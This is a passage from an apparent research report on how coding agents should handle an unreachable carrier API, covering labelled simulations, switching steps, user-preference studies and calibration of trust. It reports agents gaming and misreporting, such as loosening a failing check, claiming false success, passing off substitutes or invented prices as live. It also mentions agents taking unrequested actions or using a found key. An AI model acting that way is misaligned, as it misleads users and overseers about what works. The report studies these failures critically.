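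A provider's test mode also makes the tests less circular, because the provider wrote it. If the agent has misunderstood the login, the provider's system can reject the request, whereas the agent's own simulation would probably accept it. But test mode may still miss the weight error. FedEx's test system returns a predefined rate, so a request in the wrong unit could get the same reply as a correct one. Similarly, Stripe's identity-checking product performs no checks in the sandbox. If the owner can get a test key quickly, the agent should use it to test the login and request format, but still label the prices as simulated.

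### Where the label has to appear

The owner reads the agent's message, but a developer who joins next month probably won't, so the label has to appear in several places.

| Place | Example | Who sees it | How people lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final message | "I invented these prices." | The owner | They close the chat, or join the project later |
| File and class names | `simulated_carrier.py`, `SimulatedCarrier` | Developers and later agents | They rename the file or copy code out of it |
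| Configuration | `CARRIER_MODE=simulated` | Whoever sets up the server | They copy the settings without reading them |
| Running program | "SIMULATED PRICE $7.50" | Anyone who opens the page | They hide the text because it looks untidy |

The agent should use the same word to label the simulation everywhere. If it writes "mock" in the code, "demo" in the settings and "sample" on the page, a developer who searches for one word will miss the others. "Test mode" is a poor choice because it suggests that the carrier's own test system supplied the prices.

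Saved data needs a label too. An order with a simulated $7.50 delivery charge looks like any other order in a spreadsheet, and six months later the owner may use it to work out the average delivery cost. If the shop saves the `live` field with each order, the owner can filter out the simulated charges.

Labels matter most when somebody else takes over the code. Without a label, a colleague who opens the project sees plausible prices at checkout and has little reason to ask where they came from. A later agent might not read a warning in the project's documentation, since most of Matter's agents never opened the file about the missing package. An agent might also remove a label it has read. Claude Code loosened the check on the number of calls because the test was failing, and an agent fixing a failing checkout page could delete "SIMULATED PRICE" for the same reason. Neither study followed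 a label from one developer or agent to the next, so they don't show how often labels are missed or removed.

The check in `take_payment` is safer than labels because it still works when people ignore them. The agent can add an automated test that fails if a simulated price appears without its label. It can also give the simulation an expiry date, after which the checkout shows an error explaining that the prices were invented and describing how to switch to the carrier. Expiry could ruin a demonstration, so the owner should choose the date.

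Hora and Robbes recommend putting guidance on mocks in the instruction file that a coding agent reads when it starts. For the candle shop, a line such as "Prices from SimulatedCarrier are invented, so do not report them as real or remove their label" takes almost no effort to add. Matter's results suggest that an agent may break such a rule, so the rule shouldn't be the only protection.

### Switching to the real carrier

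The switching instructions should tell the owner which key to get, which setting to change, which call to make first, what result to expect and what to delete afterwards. For the candle shop they might read:

> To replace the simulated prices with real ones:
>
> 1. In the carrier's developer portal, create a production key that can request prices. A test key may return made-up prices. Save the key somewhere safe immediately, because the portal may show it only once.
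> 2. Add the carrier's domain to the allowed list in this environment's settings.
> 3. Run `python try_carrier.py`. Enter the key and the price that the carrier's website shows your account for a 2 kg parcel to Chicago. You should see MATCH and the price. The script calls the real carrier even while the shop is in simulated mode.
> 4. If you see MISMATCH or an error, leave the shop in simulated mode and paste the result here without the key.
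> 5. If you see MATCH, save the key as `CARRIER_KEY` in the shop's secret settings and change `CARRIER_MODE` from `simulated` to `live`. Reload the checkout. "SIMULATED PRICE" should disappear, and the Chicago price should be the one you just checked.
> 6. Then ask me to remove the simulated option and the practice orders.

The owner makes the first real request before changing the setting, so customers don't see the result if it fails. Stripe similarly recommends that developers moving to live keys first load the test key from a secrets vault instead of the code, and confirm that the application still works before swapping in the live key. If the application then breaks, the way it loads keys is unlikely to be the cause.

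The expected result has to be specific. An owner told only to "check that it works" would see a price but couldn't tell whether it was right, and a shop still in simulated mode would pass that check. The label's disappearance confirms that the setting took effect, and a matching price confirms that the request was right for at least one parcel.

The agent can keep the simulation for tests, because it can time out on request and the real carrier won't. It should first correct the simulation to match the real reply. It can then move `simulated_carrier.py` into the tests folder and remove the `simulated` option from `make_carrier`, so that no setting can bring invented prices back to the checkout. Hora and Robbes point out that passing tests are reassuring only if the mocks match the real code, and that they can stop matching as that code changes. Somebody should compare the simulation with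 the real replies again whenever the carrier announces a new version.

### When the user asked for live prices

The owner asked for the carrier's live prices, which a simulation can't provide. The simulation also adds code that somebody has to review, label and later remove. An agent that spends an hour simulating the carrier realistically may spend less time checking the real client, which the owner will keep. These are good reasons not to build a simulation automatically.

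Whether a simulated client is worth delivering depends on whether anybody needs the page before the carrier is available. Suppose the carrier takes ten working days to approve the account, and a designer needs three days to lay out the checkout around the prices. With simulated prices, the designer can finish during the wait, and the shop can go live soon after the tenth day. If the designer waits for real prices, the shop can't go live until the thirteenth. If the owner can create a key in ten minutes, the simulation saves almost no time, and somebody still has to remove it.

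Something simpler than a simulated client is often enough. The designer needs only three numbers typed into a draft to judge whether three prices fit on the page. A simulated client is worth the extra work when the page has to react, for example by changing the price with the basket or showing a message when a parcel is overweight.

If the owner is available, the agent can ask in the same message that requests the key, "Would you like simulated prices on the page while we wait?" If the owner is away, the agent should write the real client first and leave "Delivery price unavailable" on the page. It should add a simulation only if the owner's original request gives a reason for one, such as "I'm showing this to my business partner on Friday." It should also keep the simulation off a shop that is already taking orders, because customers there need a real delivery price or a plain statement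 that there isn't one.

Before Friday, the owner may ask the agent to hide the label because it spoils the page. If the partner already knows that the prices are invented, hiding it does little harm. But if the partner is deciding whether to invest in the shop, an unlabelled $7.50 will suggest that the connection to the carrier already works.

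## Which response users prefer

"Prefer" can mean three things. A stated preference is what users say they want, usually before they receive any work. A preference in use is what they show by accepting, correcting or discarding the work they receive. An informed preference is what they would choose after learning whether the integration worked.

The candle shop owner could prefer a different response at each stage of the job. Before it starts, the owner tells the agent to ask for anything it's missing. When the agent asks for a carrier key, the owner finds a long form in the developer portal and asks to see something first. The agent builds a labelled simulated client, and the owner happily spends half an hour adding candles to the basket. Two weeks later the key arrives, and the real client works on the first attempt. The owner now thinks the simulation was a waste of time and would have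 chosen untested code.

If the carrier had rejected the client's first request, the same owner might wish the agent had insisted on a key at the start. An informed preference therefore depends partly on luck. With the eight assumptions from the earlier example, untested code would work the first time for about 66 owners in 100, so a researcher would have to ask many owners to learn which response is better on average.

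No published study appears to have compared users' preferences among the three responses. The available evidence is indirect and comes mainly from logs of users reacting to other agent behavior and from an experiment with two kinds of coding assistant.

### What users push back on

Session logs are the best evidence of what users prefer in practice. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that publishes their conversations with coding agents. An AI model sorted the users' messages by type. A correction redirects the agent or supplies something it missed, a rejection refuses or undoes the work without offering a fix, and a failure report tells the agent that its work is broken.

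In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in one of these three ways in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The 45.7% doesn't separate the three, so it doesn't show how often users refused work they hadn't wanted. It is also approximate, because the model's labels for pushback matched human labels in only 79 of 100 test cases.

Users clearly don't hesitate to complain, but a count of complaints would be a poor way to choose between the responses to an unreachable carrier. This is how the definitions might apply to the candle shop:

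| What the agent delivered | The owner's next message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a key | "I've saved the key, carry on" | Not pushback |
| Untested integration code | "I ran the script and got an error" | Failure report |
| A labelled simulated client | "Take the fake prices off" | Rejection |
| Invented prices reported as live | "Great, now add gift wrap" | Not pushback |

The owner with the untested code did what the agent asked, but the log would still record a failure. Nobody would complain about the dishonest response until they noticed the losses, probably in a later session. A company that trained agents to minimise pushback could end up rewarding the silent fallback.

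The amount of pushback also depends on the kind of work. On topics about the design of pages that users see, 74% of messages were pushback. A simulated client might therefore draw more complaints than a request for a key, even from owners who were glad to have it, because they can criticise the spacing and colours of a checkout page.

Some unhappy users are missing from the logs because the tool never publishes a session if the developer abandons the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues calculate that their average success rating of 73.2 out of 100 would fall to 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had ended that way and scored zero. An owner who sees the carrier's registration form and gives up would also be missing, so users may welcome requests for credentials less than the logs suggest.

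The share of code that users keep is also hard to interpret. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the first group may have received better code or may have checked it less. An owner who can't read code would keep every line, whether the agent wrote a labelled simulation or a silent fallback.

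### False claims, substitutes and unwanted questions

A second analysis of logs, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looked at what developers complained about in 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from the first release of Baumann's dataset, so the two studies overlap. An AI model found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. Some episodes belong to more than one category of complaint.

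Agents reported inaccurately on their own work in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. In one, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a feature was complete. The agent said all ten tasks were done, but the developer's next message was an error about a missing database column. Developers dislike discovering that a reported success was false. Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate reports made up a growing share of complaints, although complaints overall became less frequent.

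That is roughly one episode for every six sessions. Baumann and colleagues cite a much lower figure from the research group Transluce, which found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of the sessions in their dataset. The counts probably differ mostly because they use different definitions. Tang and colleagues include premature claims of any kind, and they count episodes, so one session can add several to the total. Their count also omits false claims that nobody caught.

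Neither study has a category for undisclosed stand-ins. In the closest of Tang's examples, a developer asked for pagination (separate pages of results). The agent instead built a list that keeps loading as the user scrolls, and called it pagination. The developer then asked how to get to the next page.

Agents did things nobody had requested in 10.20% of the episodes, or about 1,640. But Tang and colleagues also discarded about 2,060 candidate records in which the agent had done something unrequested and the developer hadn't seemed to mind. These numbers can't give an approval rate, because some developers may have undone the work by hand without saying so. They do suggest that users let many unrequested additions pass, which might include a simulated carrier.

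Developers in the logs objected both to agents that kept asking for confirmation after being told not to and to agents that marked tasks as done without waiting for required approval. Both complaints fall under the largest category, agents breaking an explicit instruction, which accounts for 38.33% of episodes. Tang and colleagues don't count the two separately, so their figures don't show which is more common.

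Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns in Baumann's sessions, while users pushed back about fifteen times as often. Some corrections probably would have been unnecessary if the agent had asked first. But Tang and colleagues note that developers often change direction when they see what the agent has made, so the pushback doesn't necessarily mean that users want more questions. The candle shop owner may not know that three delivery prices crowd the page until they appear on it, and no earlier question would have revealed the problem.

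### Liking a tool and understanding less

Users may prefer a response even when they know it has a drawback. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 students build a small web game. Half of them, chosen at random, worked with an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

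The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. They knew they understood it less well and still preferred the agent. Even the students in the chatbot group wanted an agent for future tasks, rating it 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7. They rated being able to switch between the two 4.1.

One student who used the agent wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." Others could see their website in a preview and felt no need to look at the agent's changes. The simulated client could satisfy an owner in the same way by showing a page of plausible prices. If so, owners will prefer the simulation partly because it makes checking feel unnecessary.

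The students, however, knew what they were giving up, while an owner who receives the dishonest response doesn't know that the prices are invented. The agent's code also mostly worked, and the students were earning course credit, so understanding the code poorly did them little harm. The experiment provides good evidence that people will trade understanding for a finished page, but very little evidence about whether they would accept a page that only looks finished.

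The closest evidence on informed preference comes from a smaller study, *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026). It took past sessions from 16 users of coding agents and replayed them with three different agents, while an AI model played the user. The participants ranked the agents before and after reading the replays. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice.

Those numbers are about what we would expect if the first rankings had been guesses. A random ranking of three agents will differ from a later one five times in six, which would be about 13 of the 16 participants, and will have a different first choice two times in three, or about 11. So people's first rankings seem to have been almost no help in predicting how they would rank the agents after seeing results on their own work. With 16 participants, this is only a rough comparison. The study summary mentions no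 group that ranked the agents twice without reading anything, so some people may have changed their minds regardless of what they read.

Kim and colleagues compared different agents, whereas any one agent could choose any of the three responses. Their benchmark also excludes tasks that need an outside service. Still, if users can misjudge agents this badly before seeing the results, an owner's first reaction to a simulated checkout may also be unreliable.

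### Which questions are worth asking

An owner who dislikes unnecessary questions may still welcome a useful one, so the preference for stopping probably depends on what the agent asks. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell useful questions from unnecessary ones. The method generates two plausible answers to each possible question and three programs for each answer. It runs all six programs on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two groups reliably produce different results.

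The agent in the candle shop could apply this to three questions:

- "Would you like simulated prices while we wait?" passes, because one answer puts a price on the page and the other leaves "Delivery price unavailable".
- "Should I call the setting `CARRIER_KEY` or `SHIPPING_KEY`?" fails, because customers would see the same checkout either way.
- "Could you give me a carrier key?" also fails. In a container with no network, the program behaves the same whatever the key is.

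The last result shows that a request for credentials needs a different test. Fang's method looks for missing details about what the user wants, but a key is something the agent needs to do the task. The filter could still help the agent decide which other questions to include in the same message.

Across four models and 499 programming tasks, 80 of which needed no clarification, the method asked an average of 38.0% of the questions that the benchmark lists as necessary, up from 19.3% when the model decided for itself. The share of its questions that were necessary rose slightly, from 41.6% to 45.4%. The programs improved only a little. With GPT-5.5, for example, the share that passed the tests rose from 62.5% to 64.6%.

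Fang and colleagues also built a version that reviews the agent's decisions after the work is finished, which would suit an owner who has gone to bed. On 40 small tasks, it listed 262 decisions, of which 116 (44.3%) were missing from the agent's own report. In the candle shop, a missing decision might be the guess that the box and padding weigh 200 grams. Nobody has tested whether users want such a list. In the demonstration, the agent coded for 40 seconds and the review took another 90 seconds, so an impatient user might well turn it off.

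Some benchmarks assume that users prefer to send fewer messages. Kim and colleagues lower an agent's score when the user has to send more messages than in the original session. If the user originally sent three follow-up messages and a new agent needs four, the score falls by a fifth. An agent that needed the extra message because it asked for a key would lose that fifth even if the request saved the user a week. Counting messages is a reasonable measure of effort, but it penalizes a useful reply as much as a tedious correction.

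### What may change the preference

Developers don't all want the same division of labour. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, analysed the writings of four early adopters from 2025 and then surveyed developers in 2026. In both years, people remained accountable for the result, but agents did more of the work in 2026. Developers mostly thought of collaboration as dividing the work into steps for the human, the agent or both.

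The early adopters also kept architectural decisions for themselves. Adding a simulated carrier to an application is arguably such a decision, so they would probably want the agent to ask first. Ververs and colleagues found preferences with no engineering justification, which suggests that some of the disagreement is a matter of taste. An agent can't work out a user's taste from the circumstances, but the user can state it once in the instruction file.

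Circumstances should still matter. The predictions below are hypotheses, since none of these studies varied the circumstances while comparing the three responses.

| Circumstance | Response the user would probably prefer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The user is at the desk | Stop and ask | A reply takes a minute |
| The user is away | Untested code, with a request for the key | The work continues overnight |
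| The user already has a key | Stop and ask | A live test is minutes away |
| The key will take weeks | Simulated client, if somebody needs the page before then | There is something to try during the wait |
| The software is a prototype | Simulated client | Nobody will pay the prices shown |
| The software is a product | Stop and ask, or untested code | Customers could see invented prices |
| The user can read code | Untested code | The user can check it and fix small faults |
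| The user cannot read code | Simulated client at first | It is the only response the user can try without help |

The hypotheses often conflict. The candle shop owner is at the desk, which favours asking. But the owner has no key and can't read code, and both facts favour the simulation. The shop is also a real product, which counts against the simulation. The lack of a key seems likely to matter most, because without one, "stop and ask" leaves the owner with nothing for weeks.

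Preference in use and informed preference are also most likely to differ in the last row. An owner who can't read code gains the most from a page to click through but is the least able to notice that the real client code behind it is wrong.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test this with a mock shop. Each participant would ask an agent for live delivery prices and receive one of the three responses, chosen at random. The researchers would write the responses in advance and put the same real client in both the untested version and the simulated one. Any difference in ratings would then come from the response and not from variation in the quality of the agent's code.

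A second random draw would decide whether each participant can get a key. Half would get one within ten minutes, and the other half would learn that the carrier hasn't approved their account. If the agent has stopped and asked, and the participant then gets the key, the agent would return twenty minutes later with a client it has tested live, since that is the main benefit of stopping.

The researchers would measure each kind of preference separately:

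1. Before the task, participants read a short description of each response and rank the three.
2. When the work arrives, they rate it from 1 to 7. The researchers also record what they do next, such as running the script, asking for changes or moving on.
3. After the live test, they rate the work again and choose a response for the next service they need to connect.

Participants without a key would give their second rating after the same interval but with no test result. If their ratings fell as much as everyone else's, the cause would be time or boredom rather than the test result. After the second rating, the researchers would run the live test for them, show them the result and ask for a third rating.

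The untested clients should contain a fault for half the participants, again at random, because the informed preference may depend on how often such code fails. Here is an invented example. Suppose people rate untested code 6 when it turns out to work and 3 when it doesn't, and rate the simulated client 5.5 and 4.5. If a fraction *f* of clients fail, the average ratings are

untested code: 6 − 3*f*

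simulated client: 5.5 − *f*

Users like the two responses equally on average when *f*, the share of clients that fail, is 25%. If one client in ten fails, they prefer the untested code on average, by 5.7 to 5.4. At the 34% from the eight-assumption example, they prefer the simulated client, by about 5.2 to 5.0. A study in which every client worked would miss this reversal and find that untested code was better.

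Three responses and two key conditions would make six groups. About 84 people in each, or 504 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two responses in the same key condition, after allowing for three comparisons. Half the participants should be able to read code, though testing whether this ability changes the preference would take a larger sample. Every participant should also earn a small bonus for each order the checkout prices correctly, so that wrong prices cost them money.

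A fourth group could receive the dishonest response, provided the researchers explained the deception afterwards. If this group gave the highest ratings when the response arrived and the lowest after the live test, companies that train agents on immediate ratings would have a strong reason to collect ratings later.

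## Which response lets users judge what works

An owner can like a response and still not know from it whether the shop is ready to open on Monday. To judge that, the owner needs three things:

- confidence in each part of the software that matches how often such parts work
- a cheap way to check a part before relying on it
- information that still reaches whoever uses the code later, including people and agents who never saw the original message

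*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), a position paper, similarly defines verification as a user's ability to assess whether an agent's output is correct. It recommends giving users evidence they can judge instead of relying only on tests. This report's definition also includes later users, because the person who depends on the checkout next year may not be the one who asked for it.

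The owner's confidence has to be accurate for each part, because an owner who is equally sure of every part can't tell which to check first, as in the ten-feature example.

### Scoring the owner's confidence

The Brier score is the squared difference between a person's confidence that the software works and the outcome, which is 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. An owner who was 95% sure the client works scores (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 if it does and (0 − 0.95)² = 0.9025 if it fails.

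In the eight-assumption example, the client had a 66% chance of working the first time. If the dishonest message leaves the owner 95% confident, the expected score is

0.66 × 0.0025 + 0.34 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.31

The table gives the same calculation for other owners, and for a better agent whose clients work 90% of the time.

| What the owner has seen | Assumed confidence | Score if 66% of clients work | Score if 90% work |
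|---|---|---|---|
| Invented prices reported as live | 95% | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| A label that gives the true odds | 66% or 90% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| A convincing simulation | 80% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| The result of a live test | Close to 0% or 100% | Near zero | Near zero |

All the confidence levels are assumptions. The 80% is a guess at how much a page of plausible prices might reassure someone who has read the label, and nobody seems to have measured this effect.

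If *p* is the chance that the client works and *c* is the owner's confidence, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²

An honest label can remove only the second term, which is 0.08 of the misled owner's 0.31. The other 0.22 comes from not knowing whether this client is good, and the owner can reduce it only by learning more about the client. On these numbers, a live test is worth more than two and a half times as much as a perfect label.

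When 90% of clients work, the misled owner scores slightly better than the owner with the simulation. An agent that lies about a reliable client can leave the owner well calibrated by luck, so a good Brier score is not evidence that the agent was honest. The advantage of an honest label over a lie shrinks as agents get better at writing clients, at least by this measure.

Even the small gap between 0.22 and 0.24 can change a decision. Suppose a faulty client would cost the owner $100 before anybody noticed, or about 27 parcels at $3.70 each. The owner has a key, and a friend charges $25 to run the live test. An owner who is 80% confident that the client works expects to lose $20 by skipping the test, so they skip it. The true expected loss is $34, so an owner who knew the odds would pay the friend.

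Scoring only the client understates the simulation's value, though, because its main use is to test the page. Suppose the page has an 80% chance of handling every basket correctly. An owner who knows those odds but can't try the page scores 0.16 on whether it works. Trying it with the simulation lowers that score to nearly zero and adds only 0.02 to the score for the client. The simulation would then do more harm than good only if mistakes about the client mattered about eight times as much as mistakes about the page. They might matter that much in a shop that is taking orders, where a wrong price loses money on every parcel.

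### The argument for each response

The case for choosing between the responses by whether the owner has a key rests on three premises:

1. Honest labels give the owner calibrated confidence.
2. Only a live test shows whether this integration works.
3. A request for credentials leads to a live test only if the user can supply them.

If these are true, stopping to ask is best when a key is available, because the owner will soon have a client that has passed a live test. Without a key, stopping leaves the owner nothing to judge, so untested code with a specific label or a labelled simulation is better.

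| Response | The owner can create a key in ten minutes | The owner will have no key for weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and ask | A client that the agent has tested live | No client to judge |
| Untested code with a specific label | A live test as soon as somebody runs the script | A list of what the agent checked, and a script for later |
| Labelled simulation | A live test, if the invented prices don't distract the owner from running it | The same list and script, and a page to try, with some risk of overconfidence |

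### Do honest labels give calibrated confidence?

An agent may not know the odds. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models reported an average confidence of 94% across tasks, regardless of how good their explanations were. If an agent wrote "I am 94% sure this will work" about a client with a 66% chance of working, the owner would be about as overconfident as after reading the dishonest message.

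That is a good reason for an agent to report what it observed instead of a percentage. But an owner who doesn't read code can't turn "this client has never contacted the carrier" into 66%. A harness developer could record how often clients with such a label pass their first live test, and then add to the label, "About two in three clients like this one work the first time." Until somebody collects that figure, an honest label can prevent a false belief, but the owner still won't know how likely the client is to work.

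People may also read a warning and rely on the answer anyway. Researchers call this overreliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways to reduce it with 400 people. Participants answered a question, received a language model's advice, which was as likely to be bad as good, and answered again. Some saw advice followed by a plain disclaimer that began, "Remember to verify this information." Others saw advice with its uncertain words highlighted, and others saw advice that implied an answer without stating it.

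On logic questions, the disclaimer helped people both reject bad advice and follow good advice. When their own answer differed from the model's, people who saw the disclaimer rejected bad advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% without it, and followed good advice 71% of the time, compared with 66%. Highlighting also led people to reject more bad advice, but it reduced how often they followed good advice to 52%. In a second task, people guessed how many beans were in a jar, and none of the three methods reliably helped them choose when to follow the advice. The disclaimer's success on the logic questions was one of several comparisons and had a p-value of 0.04, so it could be luck.

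More detailed warnings may discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered medical questions with an AI model's help. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each step of its reasoning or for each word. None of the scores made people significantly more accurate. Scores for each word raised the share who agreed with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw scores for each step clicked the links provided less often (32% of the time, compared with 56%) and searched the web less.

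This is a problem for the specific label recommended earlier for untested code. An owner who reads a tidy list of four passed checks and five open questions may feel that somebody has already done the checking. Unlike the reasoning scores, the label ends with a command to run, but no study has tested whether that is enough to keep people checking.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence level relied on it more overall, and their reliance better matched whether it was correct. Everybody used the version without confidence levels first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites experiments in which giving reasons why an AI might be wrong reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. "The carrier may read 2 as pounds" is one such reason. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*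 (2026), a review, describes an experiment where explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

The same review concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior. Surveys fit that conclusion. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Seventy percent thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so a general warning would have told most of them nothing new. Respondents disliked such warnings and responded better to guidance on checking the results. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a much weaker survey by a school student, found that the position of a disclaimer made no significant difference to how much 52 people thought it had influenced them.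 People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so the ratings probably don't measure much.

Most of this research tests a different kind of warning from the one the candle shop needs. Bo and colleagues put the same disclaimer on good and bad advice, so it gave people no way to tell the two apart. Villavicencio and colleagues used uncertainty scores from a model that is often overconfident, because they wanted to test scores like those in current products. "This client has never contacted the carrier" would appear only on code without a live test, so it separates riskier code from safer code. The experiments are good evidence that owners will ignore or misread many warnings, but weaker evidence against a specific, true label.

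### How people check an agent's work

If labels only partly work, the owner's checks matter more. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected scientists' accounts of how they evaluated code from an AI tool. Over half (52.8%) mentioned running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of people who build software mainly by prompting an AI, the only respondents who reported never checking the code before using it were non-developers.

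Running the software and looking at the result is sensible, but it won't show the candle shop owner whether a $7.50 delivery price is real. The owner needs a price from another source to compare it with, which is why `try_carrier.py` takes one as input.

People also misremember what an agent has built. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 programmers' beliefs about their software with the code itself. Each programmer did one task with Claude Code and one with Aporia, a tool that asks yes-or-no design questions and keeps the answers in a short list. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules it followed, such as who could open a paper submitted to a conference.

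When programmers used Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described were wrong, compared with 4.7% when they used Aporia. One programmer wrote that unrelated users "can see nothing", but the code let those users open the paper's PDF. So even programmers who have just spent 25 minutes on a task can be wrong about who can open private documents.

The programmers also rated their confidence before and after describing the rules. With Aporia, the two ratings were closely related (correlation 0.70), which suggests that they had already thought their designs through. With Claude Code, the correlation was only 0.26, and several people began to doubt their design while filling in the survey. The difference in wrong rules is more convincing, because with so few participants the gap between these correlations could easily be chance (a rough test gives p ≈ 0.16).

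Aporia also wrote tests for every decision, but 11 of the 14 programmers said they didn't always engage with either tool's tests. They rated the list of decisions 4.4 out of 5 and the tests 3.3. An agent reporting on the candle shop should therefore put its assumptions in a short list and not expect anybody to find them in test files. People can still respond to a list without thinking, and one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.

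A tool that shows people the changes directly may help too. *Rasoi* (2026) tested such a tool with 12 developers. Ten agreed that it made them more confident in their own understanding of the system, but only two agreed that it increased their trust in the agent. A good check should have roughly this effect, although confidence in one's own understanding can also be misplaced.

Asking the agent to check itself is less promising. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded ten experienced developers as they used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application. They grouped the developers by how many tests their code passed and how well they could explain that code. The two groups that most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time running command-line tests themselves.

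One of those groups was a single developer, who asked for a check in 29.5% of prompts. This developer's code passed 112 of 136 tests, but they scored zero for understanding it and said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another developer explained their code well and tested it more, but it passed only 31 tests. Ten people are too few to show that asking the agent to check makes people check less themselves, and Qiao and colleagues don't claim that it does. People may also ask for a check because they lack the skill to do it, as the candle shop owner does.

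For that owner, running the script is safer than asking the agent "Are you sure the prices are right?" because the script gets a number from the carrier, while the agent will answer from the same evidence it had before.

### Can other evidence replace a live test?

If a client uses the carrier's official library, or code from another shop that already ships with the same carrier, the address and login have probably already worked for someone else. Suppose this raises the client's chance of working from 66% to 85%. A well-calibrated owner's expected score would then improve from 0.22 to 0.13, with very little work.

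It still wouldn't settle the questions about this owner's key and account. An earlier example gave software a 98% chance of working after it passed a live test. To reach 98% without that test, the agent would need to be about 99.7% certain of each of the eight independent assumptions. That seems unrealistic for facts about a private account.

A single live test can also be too narrow. A matching price for a 2 kg parcel to Chicago doesn't show that the checkout can handle a 30 kg parcel to Alaska. Each further request takes about a minute, so the owner can test a few parcels that are as different as possible. The premise holds if "works" means "works for parcels like the ones tested".

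### Does a request for credentials lead to a live test?

Handing over a key doesn't guarantee a live test. The owner may save the key and never run the script, or the agent may mistake an error for a success, as some did in the Stripe exercises. When an agent asks for a key, it should therefore name the test and the expected result, for example "Once the key is there, I'll request one price and compare it with the one on the carrier's website."

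An owner without a key can also register for one, so a request may lead to a live test in three weeks even if it produces nothing today. The agent should still ask in that case, but not wait for an answer.

### Combining the responses

The best default is usually for the agent to ask for access at once, write the real client unless pausing is better under the waiting rule, and add a simulation only if somebody needs to judge the page before the key arrives.

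A combined response has more to explain, so the important facts can easily get lost. For the candle shop, the message might read:

> The checkout cannot show real delivery prices yet. I have written the carrier client, but it has never contacted the carrier. To test it, I need a carrier key that can only request prices, saved on the secrets page of this environment's settings, and permission for this environment to reach the carrier's address. For now the checkout shows "Delivery price unavailable". `CARRIER_STATUS.md` lists what I checked, what I guessed and how to run a live test. If you need to show somebody the page before the key arrives, I can add simulated prices.

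The owner can learn the state of the shop from the first two sentences of the response, and what to do about it by the end of the second paragraph. The status file has the details for the next developer or agent.

If the owner is away all night, the combination works well as long as the messages stay up to date. Suppose the agent asks for the key at 9 p.m. and adds, "I have changed no files." By morning it has written the client, so that statement is no longer true, but the owner may read it first. The agent should finish with one message that replaces the earlier ones. It should also spend the night on checks that use outside evidence, such as the carrier's schema, rather than on more tests against its own simulation.

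A temporary outage needs a different response, because the owner has nothing to supply. If the agent asks for a key, the owner may replace one that was fine. The agent should retry a few times, then report what it saw and when it will try again:

> The carrier's server returned "service unavailable" for all four of my requests between 2:10 and 2:40. The client passed a live test yesterday and I haven't changed it since, so I have no reason to think the code or your key is at fault. I'll try again at 3:40.

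The owner needs to know both that the client is very likely correct and that it isn't working at the moment. If the client had never passed a live test, the outage would leave the chance that it's correct at 66%. The agent also can't always recognise an outage. A request could time out because the server failed or because a firewall blocked it, so the agent should mention both possibilities in its report.

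If an agent finds a key on the machine that nobody offered for this task, the earlier rule still applies and the agent has to ask before using it. This is the hardest case for a standard based on what users can judge, because using the key would give the owner a live test within a minute, and the agent could disclose everything it did. That might look like the best response under the three parts of the definition, but the definition covers whether users can judge what works, not what the agent is allowed to do.

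Testing with a key from another account could show that the login code works, but not that the candle shop's account has permission to request prices or pays the same rates. The agent can ask, "I found a carrier key in the folder `soap-shop`. May I use it for one price request?" If the owner says yes, the agent should say in its report whose account the price came from.

### When an agent reports to another agent

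Some harnesses have one agent assign work to others and combine their reports. The agent that wrote the carrier client may then never speak to the owner, so its warning reaches the owner only if every summary in between includes it. If each agent keeps the warning 90% of the time, it will get through three summaries about 73% of the time.

The receiving agent may also believe a confident report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether models can recognise false success in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Software had already checked whether each task was complete, for example whether the refund appeared in the database. The agent ended by claiming success in about 36% of the 1,730 failures.

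Five models then judged a sample of the conversations under several sets of instructions. Advani measured how often a judge would find a false success more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the best judge reached 64%. That judge did best when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving it the full task requirements helped no more than removing the message did.

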